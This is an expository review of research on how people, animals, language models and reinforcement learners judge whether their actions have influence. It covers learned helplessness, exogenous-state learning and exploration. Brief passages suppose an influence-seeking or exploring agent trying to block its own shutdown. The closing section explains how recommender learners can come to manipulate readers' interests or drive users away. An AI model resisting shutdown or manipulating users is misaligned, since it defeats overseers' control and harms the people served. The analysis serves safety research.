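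Some people may believe in an effect even after noticing that the outcome is just as likely without the cause. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, describes the proposal that people who see the outcome occur without the cause imagine that something else caused it. For example, they might assume that a patient who recovered without the drug had a stronger constitution. Such a difference between patients could cancel out the drug's effect in the data, as in the smoking model, so the objection is fair unless the patients were assigned at random.

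### What instruction changes

According to Matute and colleagues, people who are told to find out whether they have control, and to act on about half the trials, tend to detect accurately when they have none. Blanco and colleagues compared two sets of instructions in the flash task. People given analytic instructions pressed on 48% of trials and rated their control at 26, while people given instructions closer to everyday life pressed on 65% and rated their control at 31. The ratings differ by only about one standard error, so the difference by itself is weak evidence that the instructions changed what people believed as well as how often they pressed.

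Chow and colleagues tried teaching people the reasoning behind a clinical trial. One group read a page explaining that a drug works only if treated patients recover more often than untreated ones. A second group read the same page and also judged three made-up claims by drug companies, with feedback. Over both experiments, the instruction lowered ratings of a useless drug by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. When 80% of patients recovered, even people who had completed the exercises rated the drug clearly above zero.

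Chow and colleagues attribute the improvement to people treating fewer patients and so seeing more untreated recoveries. This accounted for about 3.5 of the 7 points. They found no significant direct effect of the instruction on how people judged what they saw, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 10 points to an increase of 2, so the experiments do not rule one out. In another experiment, which showed all the results on one screen, the instruction did improve judgment directly. People seem better able to make the comparison when they don't have to rely on memory.

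### Are depressed people more accurate?

Alloy and Abramson's result became famous as "depressive realism", the idea that depressed people see their lack of control more clearly. Blanco and colleagues proposed that the difference comes from how often people press. In their first study, students with more depressive symptoms pressed less often, and symptoms no longer predicted ratings of control once the analysis accounted for pressing. The link between mood and ratings also disappeared when the instructions set how often people pressed.

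The original finding has replicated poorly. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated part of the 1979 work with two samples. People with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in the first sample, and symptoms predicted no particular bias in the second, according to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had redone only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, and that later research had tied the effect to particular conditions. The effect may exist in some narrower form, but the general claim has little support.

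Low ratings of useless buttons would not be enough to show that someone can recognize a lack of control. Someone who always answers "no control" would rate those buttons correctly but would also deny having control over buttons that work. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* reports something close to this in patients. They were consistently more negative than other people, and when they seemed more accurate about having no control, it was largely because they had applied a wrong rule to less accurate information.

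### Learned helplessness

Animals can make the opposite error and fail to act when acting would work. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier held pairs of dogs in harnesses and gave them electric shocks. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel. The other dog's shocks began and ended at the same moments, but pressing its panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks.

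Later the experimenters put each dog in a box where jumping a low barrier would end the shock. Dogs that had controlled their earlier shocks learned to jump as readily as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of their partners did not learn. Since both dogs in each pair had received the same shocks, the shocks alone could not explain the difference.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that their actions had no effect on the shocks. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) recounts their argument, which used the two probabilities in ΔP. In this argument, a dog compares how often shocks end when it acts and when it does not, and finds the two equal for everything it tries. It then expects its actions to be useless in the new box too, and stops trying. In a further experiment, dogs that first had control over shocks did not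 become helpless after later shocks they could not control.

This theory could not easily explain some findings, such as the helplessness wearing off after two or three days. In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed it. They proposed that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, by strongly activating serotonin cells in the brainstem's dorsal raphe nucleus. An animal can instead learn that it has control. The medial prefrontal cortex detects this control and inhibits the brainstem cells, and the learning also protects the animal during later shocks.

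Two kinds of experiment on rats favour the revision. Baratta and colleagues report that activating the serotonin cells with drugs, without any shock, produced the same later behaviour, although those rats had experienced no uncontrollable event from which to learn a lack of control. Researchers also silenced the prefrontal region in rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel. These rats still learned to turn the wheel, but afterwards they behaved like rats that had had no control. If helplessness came from learning that actions are useless, they would have needed no protection from it, because they had learned that turning the wheel worked. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) treats this silencing as the intervention that separates the theories.

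The rats could therefore become passive without having learned that their actions made no difference. An animal that has concluded it has no influence and one that has merely shut down both sit still, and neither finds out that jumping would work. So inaction is poor evidence that an animal, or any other agent, has learned it has no influence.

### Language models reading about a useless drug

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave the drug task to three language models from 2024. They wrote 1,000 null scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients and saying whether each patient took a treatment and whether they recovered. The treatments included invented medicines, placeholders such as "treatment A", alternative therapies and established drugs. Most prompts told the model to act as a hospital doctor, and all asked for a number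 from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), with no explanation. The researchers ran each scenario ten times.

| Model | Mean rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Prior knowledge of particular drugs does not explain the results. It would justify a high rating for paracetamol against fever, whatever the list contained, but the models rated invented and unnamed treatments at least as high.

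Other features of the task do weaken them. The scale has no negative end, so any uncertainty pushes the average above zero. In the one list that Carro and colleagues print, half of the 26 patients who took the drug recovered, as did half of the six who didn't. With so few patients, someone who started with no opinion and counted a harmful drug as zero would still expect an effect of about 9 percentage points. That can't justify a rating of 76, but it makes zero less obviously the right answer. The table meant to summarise the same list has 13 of 16 patients recovering in each group. Both versions are null, but they differ in how common the drug and recovery are, the features that change human ratings.

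The prompts also left the models no room to work out the two recovery rates before answering. Carro and colleagues name this as a limitation and add that models may avoid extreme numbers. An earlier version of the work, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), suggests that the format matters. They had the same models write headlines for 1,000 research abstracts reporting spurious correlations. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, writing as a journalist, implied causation in 17.5% of headlines, compared with 22% in a study of press releases written by people. These models did not reliably use contingency when they had to answer immediately, but this is poor evidence about current models that reason before they reply.

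These results are weaker still as evidence of what a model believes about its own actions, because the models treated no patients and made no choices. A model could judge such a list perfectly and still misjudge what its own outputs do. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) points out that in its first stage of training, on existing text, a language model never encounters the consequences of its outputs. Later training changes this, and the resulting models respond differently to text they wrote themselves. The first stage can therefore teach a model about other people's drug trials, but not about its own influence.

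### Language models and the effects of their own choices

Some newer tests let the model make choices. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had models bet on a slot machine and classified their comments. Some comments treated the outcome as if it depended on a strategy or system, but they may only imitate how gamblers write. It would be better evidence if a model changed its bets because of the supposed system.

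In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Richards, Gopnik and Precup, 2026), adults and language models placed objects on a machine to find out which ones activated it. Under one kind of rule, the machine activated only when two particular objects were on it together, so testing either alone would show no effect. Adults are usually bad at working out such rules when they only watch, but they did much better when they could choose the tests. Some leading models came close to human accuracy, but they often used less efficient tests and, like people, had more difficulty with rules that required two objects.

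*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether 11 current models mistake chance for a consequence of a decision. Each of 256 tasks offered two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80 to 93% and the other with a rate of 50 to 70%. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool, which failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from this run for future use. A new session of the same model was then given the lesson, told about the failure and shown the full record of both tools before it chose one.

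With that lesson in memory, the models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant fact. The lesson added no evidence to what was already in the record. Most of the effect came from tasks where the record didn't state that failures were independent, so a recent failure might reasonably suggest a fault. But the lesson still raised the rate by about 4 percentage points where the record did state it. The chance failure clearly affected the next choice of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, while any such effect was below 10 percentage points for the five Claude and GPT models.

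Better instructions also reduced the problem here but did not eliminate it. Telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate to 7.5%. Giving it the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allowing it to say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, adapted the helplessness experiment to pairs of identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each copy answered A or B twice per game. For one copy, "B, then A" earned a reward 90% of the time and any other answer 10% of the time. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both then trained on a new game, and in all eight pairs the copy that previously had control learned faster, by an average of 4 percentage points of expected reward. Copies that had received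 no rewards learned about as fast as the twins without control, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of having control, as in the revised theory of helplessness.

The pairs had practised different answers, which might have caused the difference. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same fixed answers, but only one copy's rewards depended on them. That copy again learned faster.

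In the first experiment, starting with B also carried a small penalty. The twins without control came to answer "A, then A" in 58% of their games, while the copies with control did so in under 1%. A learner that knows its answers cannot affect its reward should avoid the penalty. The twins' behaviour is consistent with a belief that they had no influence, but the training would have produced it without that belief, because rewards unrelated to their answers pushed them in no consistent direction, while the penalty always pushed them away from B.

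## Reinforcement learners that sort the world into what they can and cannot affect

A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to collect more reward over time. Its state is everything that matters for what happens next. The parts of the state that the learner's actions do not affect are called exogenous. For a program that runs a shop's stockroom, customer demand is exogenous, but the stock on the shelves is not.

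Engineers want a learner to know which variables are exogenous mainly because this speeds up learning. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) points out that exogenous variables add variation to the reward that is unrelated to the learner's choices. Suppose the reward is the sum of a controllable part with a variance of 1 and an independent exogenous part with a variance of 99. The learner then needs about 100 times as many trials to evaluate a policy as it would if it saw only the controllable part. But subtracting the exogenous part can also increase the variance. If the two parts tend to cancel, as when a farmer's insurance pays out in bad years, the total varies less than the controllable part alone.

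An exogenous variable can still matter to an agent's decisions. The stockroom program cannot change demand, but it will order badly if it ignores demand. It should stop looking for ways to change demand but keep tracking it.

### Scoring influence in one state at a time

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that influence comes and goes. A robot arm can move an object on a table only when it is close enough to touch it. Their method gives each state a score for how much the arm's next action could tell an observer about the object's next position:

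1. Train a neural network to predict the object's next position from the current state and the action. The network outputs a mean and a variance for a normal distribution.
2. For the state in question, draw 64 actions at random and predict the object's next position after each.
3. Average the 64 predicted distributions. This average describes what an observer would expect without knowing the action.
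4. Measure how far each of the 64 predictions differs from the average, and take the mean of these differences.

In symbols, the score for variable j in state s is

C(s) = average over actions a of KL( P(next value of j | s, a) ‖ P(next value of j | s) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The result is the conditional mutual information between the action and the variable's next value. If half of the possible actions would certainly knock a cup over and the other half would certainly leave it standing, the score is one bit. If no action would make a difference, the score is zero.

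The random actions serve the same purpose as the coin in a randomised experiment. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if a variable's next value in a given state is independent of the action under one policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, it is independent under every policy, and the agent has no influence over the variable in that state. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, that someone has already divided the state into meaningful variables, and that the true probabilities are known. A hidden coin like the one in the parity example would make the score zero, but the assumption of full observation rules it out.

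The score depends on the state, not on the action the agent takes. An arm that moves away from a cup within its reach still counts as having influence, because another action would have touched the cup. This suits the question of whether an agent has influence, since an agent may be able to change something it leaves alone.

The researchers tested the score in two simulations. In one, the agent slides an object along a line by hitting it, and in the other, a robot arm picks up an object. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen state where the agent has influence scores higher than one where it doesn't.

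| Method | Sliding | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Unpredictability of the object's next position | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Whether the arm is touching the object | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention weights of a neural network | 0.42 | 0.46 |

These are good results, but the agent also needs a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no. Even at the best threshold for the robot arm, the reported accuracy implies about one error for every four states of influence correctly identified. The researchers could find that threshold only because they had separate labels for the states, based on how far the arm can move in one step.

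Seitzer and colleagues then gave the learner a bonus for being in states with high scores. With no other reward, the arm learned to grasp the object and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. When they added the bonus to an ordinary task reward, the learner reached 60% success four times faster than without it. The speedup comes from the learner seeking influence, which a designer may not want it to do when a shutdown button is within its reach.

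### Giving the learner the split in advance

Another approach divides the state into two parts before learning begins:

```
exogenous part:     next e depends only on e
controllable part:  next x depends on x, e and the action
```

Suppose the shop starts the day with 4 items, orders 5 more and faces a demand for 7, which leaves 2. Because demand doesn't depend on the order, the program can also work out what every other possible order would have left that day. An order of 3 would have left nothing, and an order of 10 would have left 7. The program therefore never has to place a bad order to learn its result.

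Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, turn this into a guarantee about regret, the total reward a learner loses compared with the best policy. They assume that the learner is told the split and knows how its actions change the controllable part, so only the exogenous part remains to be learned. With K episodes of H steps each, E exogenous states, X controllable states and A actions, the main terms in the upper bounds on regret are

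```
standard learner:         H² √(E × X × A × K)
learner given the split:  H² √(E × K)
```

apart from logarithmic factors. In one of their experiments, a program sells off a holding of shares. It has 101 possible holdings, 101 actions and 1,000 possible prices, so knowing the split makes the main term 101 times smaller. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with √(E × K).

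The experiments agree with the theory. In a taxi simulation with random traffic jams, the learner that used the split between what it could and could not affect found the best policy within a few episodes, while the standard learner needed thousands. In the share-selling task, a learner that used the split did well after 10 to 100 episodes, long before the standard one.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, reach a similar conclusion about experimenting. If the split is right and the learner knows both the reward rule and how the controllable part behaves, it can always take the action that currently looks best, and its average loss still shrinks towards zero. If it doesn't know one of these, then for every learner that never explores, there is some problem on which its total loss grows in proportion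 to the number of episodes.

Learning is also harder when the learner can't see the exogenous variable. A shop's order doesn't affect demand, but it does affect what the shop can learn about demand, because a shop that sells out doesn't know how many more items customers wanted. In *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), the best achievable regret is larger by a factor of about √r when the exogenous variable is hidden. Here r measures how many independent ways the exogenous variable can affect what happens, so at r = 100 the regret is about ten times larger.

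Wan and colleagues also prove that any decision problem with finitely many states, actions and rewards can be rewritten so that all of its randomness is exogenous. In the rewritten problem, before each step, the environment randomly draws an outcome, unseen by the agent, for every combination of state and action. The agent's action then selects which outcome happens. The draws don't depend on the action, so they count as exogenous, even though the action may completely determine the result. The parity example already has this form, with the coin as the exogenous variable.

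Finding an exogenous source of randomness doesn't show whether the agent influences the outcome. Rewriting a model so that its randomness is exogenous is also impractical, because with 10 states and 4 actions, the list of next states for each state-action pair can alone take 10⁴⁰ values. These models usefully assume that the exogenous part is small and that the engineer knows how it combines with the action.

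### When the given split is wrong

None of these learners checks whether the split it is given is correct. In the share-selling task, Maran and colleagues assume that the program's trades do not move the market price, which is reasonable for a small investor but not for a large fund. Their model-based learner estimates how the price moves by counting how often one price follows another, without taking its own trades into account.

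Suppose the price falls 70% of the time after the program sells and 50% of the time after it holds. If the program sells on 90% of steps, its estimate for both actions will settle at 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. That is 2 points too low for selling and 18 points too high for holding. More data will make the estimate more precise but will never reveal the effect of selling, because the program averages over its actions before it looks for a pattern.

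The evidence for the split has to come from elsewhere. Maran and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a dam and treats the net flow of water into the reservoir as exogenous. They acknowledge that evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which the program changes by releasing water. They justify the assumption for reservoirs whose walls are nearly vertical, so that the surface area hardly changes, and where evaporation is small compared with the inflow. This is a good argument, but it relies on knowledge of reservoirs, not on anything the learner observed.

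### Learning the split from images

A learner that sees only camera images isn't given a list of variables, so it has to recover them as well as decide which of them it affects. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes the standard model for this situation, in which both the controllable and the exogenous parts are hidden in the agent's observations.

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, do this by comparing each action with doing nothing. They give the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. Pressing the power switch changes the chance that the lamp is on, but its colour behaves as it would have done anyway. If an action affects only one variable, then in the ratio

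probability of the next image after the action ÷ probability of the next image after doing nothing,

the contributions of all the other variables cancel. The ratio therefore depends only on the variable that the action affects. The method trains a network to estimate these ratios by telling transitions under different actions apart, and the network learns a separate internal variable for each thing the actions change.

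They prove that the learned variables match the true ones, up to relabelling and rescaling, if the image preserves all information about the state, the network models the changes correctly, and each action's effect shows up in only one learned variable. Every true variable must also respond to at least one action. The theorem can therefore support a claim that the agent controls something, but not that it doesn't. A variable that the method fails to find might be exogenous, or the agent's effect on it might be too weak or too rare to detect.

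The method did better than the alternatives in three simple simulations. In the hardest, a grid world in which the agent must find a key and open a door, the average match between learned and true variables was 0.565 (1 would be perfect). Part of the shortfall is expected, because the door's position stays fixed during each episode and the agent can't change it. The method did not recover the door's vertical position, even though the agent needs to know where the door is. When the researchers removed the comparison with doing nothing, the match fell only to 0.508. With five runs of each version, that difference could easily be due to chance.

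A related technique trains a network to guess which action the agent took from the images before and after the action. Anything the action doesn't affect doesn't help with this guess, so the network should learn to ignore it. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) tested this and other methods on simulated walking and navigation with distractions such as moving backgrounds. Training the network this way first did not improve the policies it later learned, and imitating the example behaviour worked best overall. The tests measured how well the agents performed, so the results don't show whether the networks misjudged what the agent could affect or judged it correctly without benefiting.

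### Why a learned boundary can be wrong

All these methods treat a variable as uncontrollable unless the data show an effect, which is the reverse of an equivalence test. If the learner misses an effect for any reason, it therefore classifies the variable as one it cannot affect.

The simplest reason is that the learner has never been where it could have an influence. If a robot arm has never reached a cup, its data only show the cup standing still. A network trained on these data will predict that the cup stays still whatever the arm does, even in states where the arm could touch it, so the influence score will be zero. The proof by Seitzer and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the true probabilities in a given state, and the network has to estimate those for states missing from its data. They also report that networks sometimes fail to learn how actions affect objects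 even when the data contain examples.

Averaging over states makes the problem worse, as it does in an experiment. If the arm can reach the cup in one state out of 10,000 and has one bit of influence there, its average score is 0.0001 bits. A partial remedy is to train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of too little data. Seitzer and colleagues compared their score with such a method for guiding exploration and found it a viable alternative.

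The score averages over random actions, so it also depends on how many of the possible actions have an effect. Suppose a fraction of the actions always knock the cup over and the rest never do.

| Share of actions that knock the cup over | Influence score in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 64 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 |

In every row, an agent that knows the right action can decide whether the cup falls. If only one action in 1,000 works, a sample of 64 random actions will miss it about 94% of the time, and even a perfect network will then output a score of zero. Another measure, empowerment, uses the policy that maximizes influence instead of a random one. It would be one bit in every row, but it is harder to compute.

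Setting a threshold on the score therefore means deciding how much influence to ignore, much like setting the margin of an equivalence test, though usually with no bound on the error. Even an estimate of exactly zero may be weak evidence of no influence. Seitzer and colleagues approximate the divergence in a way that can give negative values, which the true divergence cannot take, and they replace those values with zero.

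Small influences can also add up. If an arm can nudge an object at each step by only a tenth of the object's typical random movement, the score for each step is about 0.002 bits, which is below the value in the table's 1-in-1,000 row. But 1,000 nudges in the same direction move the object 100 times as far as its typical random movement in one step, compared with about 32 times as far from random drift. The score covers only one step, so it also misses indirect effects, such as when an arm opens a window and the wind later blows the cup over.

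### Beliefs that prevent their own testing

A robot arm that hasn't reached a cup might still reach it later. An agent that believes an action is useless may never try it, so it never collects the data that could correct the belief.

In a hypothetical task, an agent chooses each round whether to press a lever. Pressing costs 5 cents. If the lever is disconnected, pressing does nothing else. If it is connected, each press has a one-half chance of paying 50 cents, so pressing nets an average of 20 cents per round. Not pressing earns nothing in either case.

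While the agent leaves the lever alone, it observes the same thing whether or not the lever is connected. Bayes' rule therefore leaves its probability that the lever is connected unchanged, no matter how many rounds pass.

A sensible agent also considers what it might learn from pressing. Suppose that it values reward in each round at 90% of the same reward one round earlier. If a press pays out, the agent knows that the lever is connected and can expect 20 cents in every later round, which is worth 180 cents now. Pressing is then worthwhile if

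p × ½ × (50 + 180) > 5,

which means that p must be above about 4.3%. If the agent is more patient and uses 99% instead of 90%, the cut-off falls to about 0.5%. Each press that doesn't pay halves the odds that the lever is connected, and once p falls below the cut-off, the agent stops pressing for good.

| Starting p | Weight on the next round | Failures before it gives up | Chance of giving up on a connected lever |
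|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | none, it never presses | certain |
| 1% | 99% | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 | 1 in 256 |

Each of these agents follows the best possible plan given its beliefs and its patience, yet some still end up with a false belief that they never correct. Economists call this incomplete learning. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild showed that a shop that doesn't know which of two prices will earn more may settle on the worse one forever, even if it experiments optimally.

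Learners that take the exogenous split as given face the same danger. They save time by not exploring, and Maran and colleagues call it pointless to look for links between actions and exogenous variables, since by definition there are none. That holds if the split is correct, but a learner with a wrong split skips the experiments that might have exposed the error.

### Dogmatic priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad prior can keep an agent from ever learning the truth, even if the agent considers every environment a computer could simulate. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns each of these environments a prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule.

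They prove that it may not. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, and imagine a trap world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy but gives it zero reward forever if it ever does anything else. Leike and Hutter build a prior that gives the trap world a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. As long as the agent follows the policy, the trap world and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the probability of the trap world stays at

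1 / (1 + ε),

which is 99% for ε = 0.01. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from deviating. It therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. They call this a dogmatic prior.

This agent believes that deviating would have a terrible effect, whereas the agent with the lever believes that pressing has no effect. Both beliefs last because the agent's own behaviour never tests them. Each agent's predictions about what it actually does can still be accurate. Leike and Hutter show that the problem affects Bayesian reinforcement learners in general if the designer can choose any prior, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to more classes of environment. An exception is an agent that plans further and further ahead in a world where it can always recover from its mistakes.

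Their other construction, the indifference prior, is closer to a belief that the agent has no influence. It applies to an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. At each step, a hidden random bit decides whether the agent's action is swapped for the opposite one, as in the parity example but with a new coin every time. Under this prior, the agent's observations are independent of all its actions, so every policy looks equally good. Experience doesn't change this, because learning one bit doesn't help the agent predict the next.

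Leike and Hutter consider both priors unnatural, and the indifference prior stops working if the agent starts to care about more steps than the prior was built for. An engineer is unlikely to choose either by accident. The lever example is more realistic, since an ordinary agent with a modest initial doubt can get stuck in the same way if testing means giving up some reward and the agent gives too little weight to future reward.

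### What forced exploration restores and what it costs

The usual remedy is to make the agent try actions it doesn't think are best. Suppose the agent with the lever must press it in a random 1% of rounds. If the lever is connected, the agent has about a 99.3% chance of seeing it pay within 1,000 rounds. One payment is enough to convince the agent that the lever is connected, however low p was, unless p was zero. If the lever is disconnected, the random presses cost an average of 0.05 cents per round.

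Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists as a way to reduce AIXI's problem, is less wasteful. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. If p is 1%, it presses the lever in about one round out of 100, and after two failures in about one out of 400. The presses become rarer as failures add up but never stop, so the agent eventually finds out whether the lever works.

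An agent is best at discovering its influence when it doesn't only look for effects it already suspects. Seitzer and colleagues had their robot choose exploratory actions with a large predicted effect on the object, which roughly halved the experience it needed. When the model predicted that no action would have an effect, the robot chose at random, so it was only as likely to discover an unexpected influence as an ordinary random explorer.

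With extra exploration, agents like AIXI can meet a weaker standard of success. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore designed to explore in bursts. Its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever its prior. But this standard compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent that falls into an inescapable trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap. To achieve its guarantee, BayesExp must also take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

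Even rare random actions are dangerous if some cannot be undone. Suppose an agent acts at random in 1% of rounds, and one random action in 1,000 causes permanent damage. The agent will cause this damage about once every 100,000 rounds, and almost certainly at least once in a million. Restricting exploration to actions known to be safe prevents this, but the agent then never tests its beliefs about the other actions.

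This is a serious problem for a designer who wants an agent to learn that it can't block its own shutdown. If the agent never tries, it can't learn from experience whether it could. If the designer forces it to explore, the agent will sometimes try to block the shutdown, and it may succeed. Testing the agent on a copy of the shutdown system is safer, but the results apply to the real system only if both systems respond the same way to everything the agent might do.

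## Learners that change their own data without being trained to notice

An agent can act as though it had no influence without ever having estimated its influence. Most systems that learn to predict rely on the assumption that their predictions don't affect the data they will receive later. That assumption holds for a program that classifies photographs of galaxies, but not for one that recommends news, because what people read affects what they want to read next and whether they come back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where a learner's outputs change the distribution of its later inputs (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020).

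Suppose a recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning more about its readers or by making them more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away the people who are hardest to predict. Krueger and colleagues asked which learning algorithms start changing the readers when their designers only wanted better predictions.

### Incentives that are present but hidden

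They describe an incentive with four terms, which the recommender can illustrate:

- An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. If some readers are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive the others away.
- It is hidden if the learner would not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. This can happen if the recommender trains on one click at a time, so that nothing in its training connects today's article with tomorrow's readers.
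- It is revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and training.
- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually drives readers away. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because it cannot work out which articles put people off.

The incentives that Everitt and colleagues define depend on the task and the score. Whether an incentive is hidden also depends on the learning algorithm, so two learners with the same task and score can behave differently.

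### Two small tests

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness in the next round and equals zero. If both numbers normally have a variance of one, the average squared errors per round are:

| Predictions | Error on the first number | Error on the second number | Total |
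|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and just over 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A deliberately wrong prediction would therefore reduce error in the long run. Ordinary gradient training doesn't find such a prediction, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round. Moving the second prediction away from zero only increases that error, so training moves it back toward zero.

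The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a unit more in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, but lowers its reward in the next round by a whole unit. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The agent trains only on the current round's reward, so its designers expect it to defect. Defecting counts as passing the test, because an agent that learned to cooperate would be exploiting its influence over its own future situation.

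Plain training passed both tests, and the learners almost never showed the unwanted behaviour. The later effects of their outputs were as large as ever, but nothing in their training depended on those effects. The learners had no estimate of them, so it would be wrong to say they had concluded that there were none.

### What happens when an outer loop selects among learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's gradient training (the inner loop) stayed the same. Population-based training (the outer loop) scored each learner on the same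 loss or reward as the inner loop, measured on the last step of the interval.

With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, and learners failed only when the population was large and the interval was short. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and frequent selection can spread its habits before the inner loop removes them.

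Selection has this effect because the outer loop compares learners whose scores depend on their own earlier moves. Suppose one learner habitually cooperates and another habitually defects. On the last step of the interval, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns −½, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. The inner loop compares only the moves available on that step, where the cooperator would have earned half a unit more by defecting, and so ignores how a move affects later rewards.

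This can happen even if selection takes place after every step. Suppose five learners always cooperate, and then one switches to defecting. It earns ½ while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of the cooperators. Two steps later, both defectors play against their own past defections and earn −½, so the outer loop starts to replace them with cooperators.

The problem also occurs without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues replaced that training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the interval, and the agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

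Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action, can fail without any outer loop. If each move were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent tends to repeat its moves, so most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0, and most of its defection follows defection and earns −½. Its current policy is a common cause of both moves, so its estimates mix the effect of this move with the effect of the last one. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time. These runs had an unusual start, with an artificial memory of a defection that followed a defection, and a first round that counted the previous move as cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

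### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A learner that cooperates still loses half a unit, but the benefit of one unit goes to whichever learner arrives next, which is a rival because the outer loop ranks learners against each other.

Context swapping worked well in the small tests. All the Q-learning runs passed, and population-based training produced almost as little unwanted behaviour as plain training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

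It did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In this simulation, showing readers an article increases their interest in similar ones, and readers use the service more if they like what it shows them. These effects occur whatever the learner is trying to do. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the audience.

Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests change more overall. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because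 the copies of the environment become too different from one another. Every copy of the prisoner's dilemma has the same rules, but a recommender that suits the audience in one copy may be wrong for the audience in the next.

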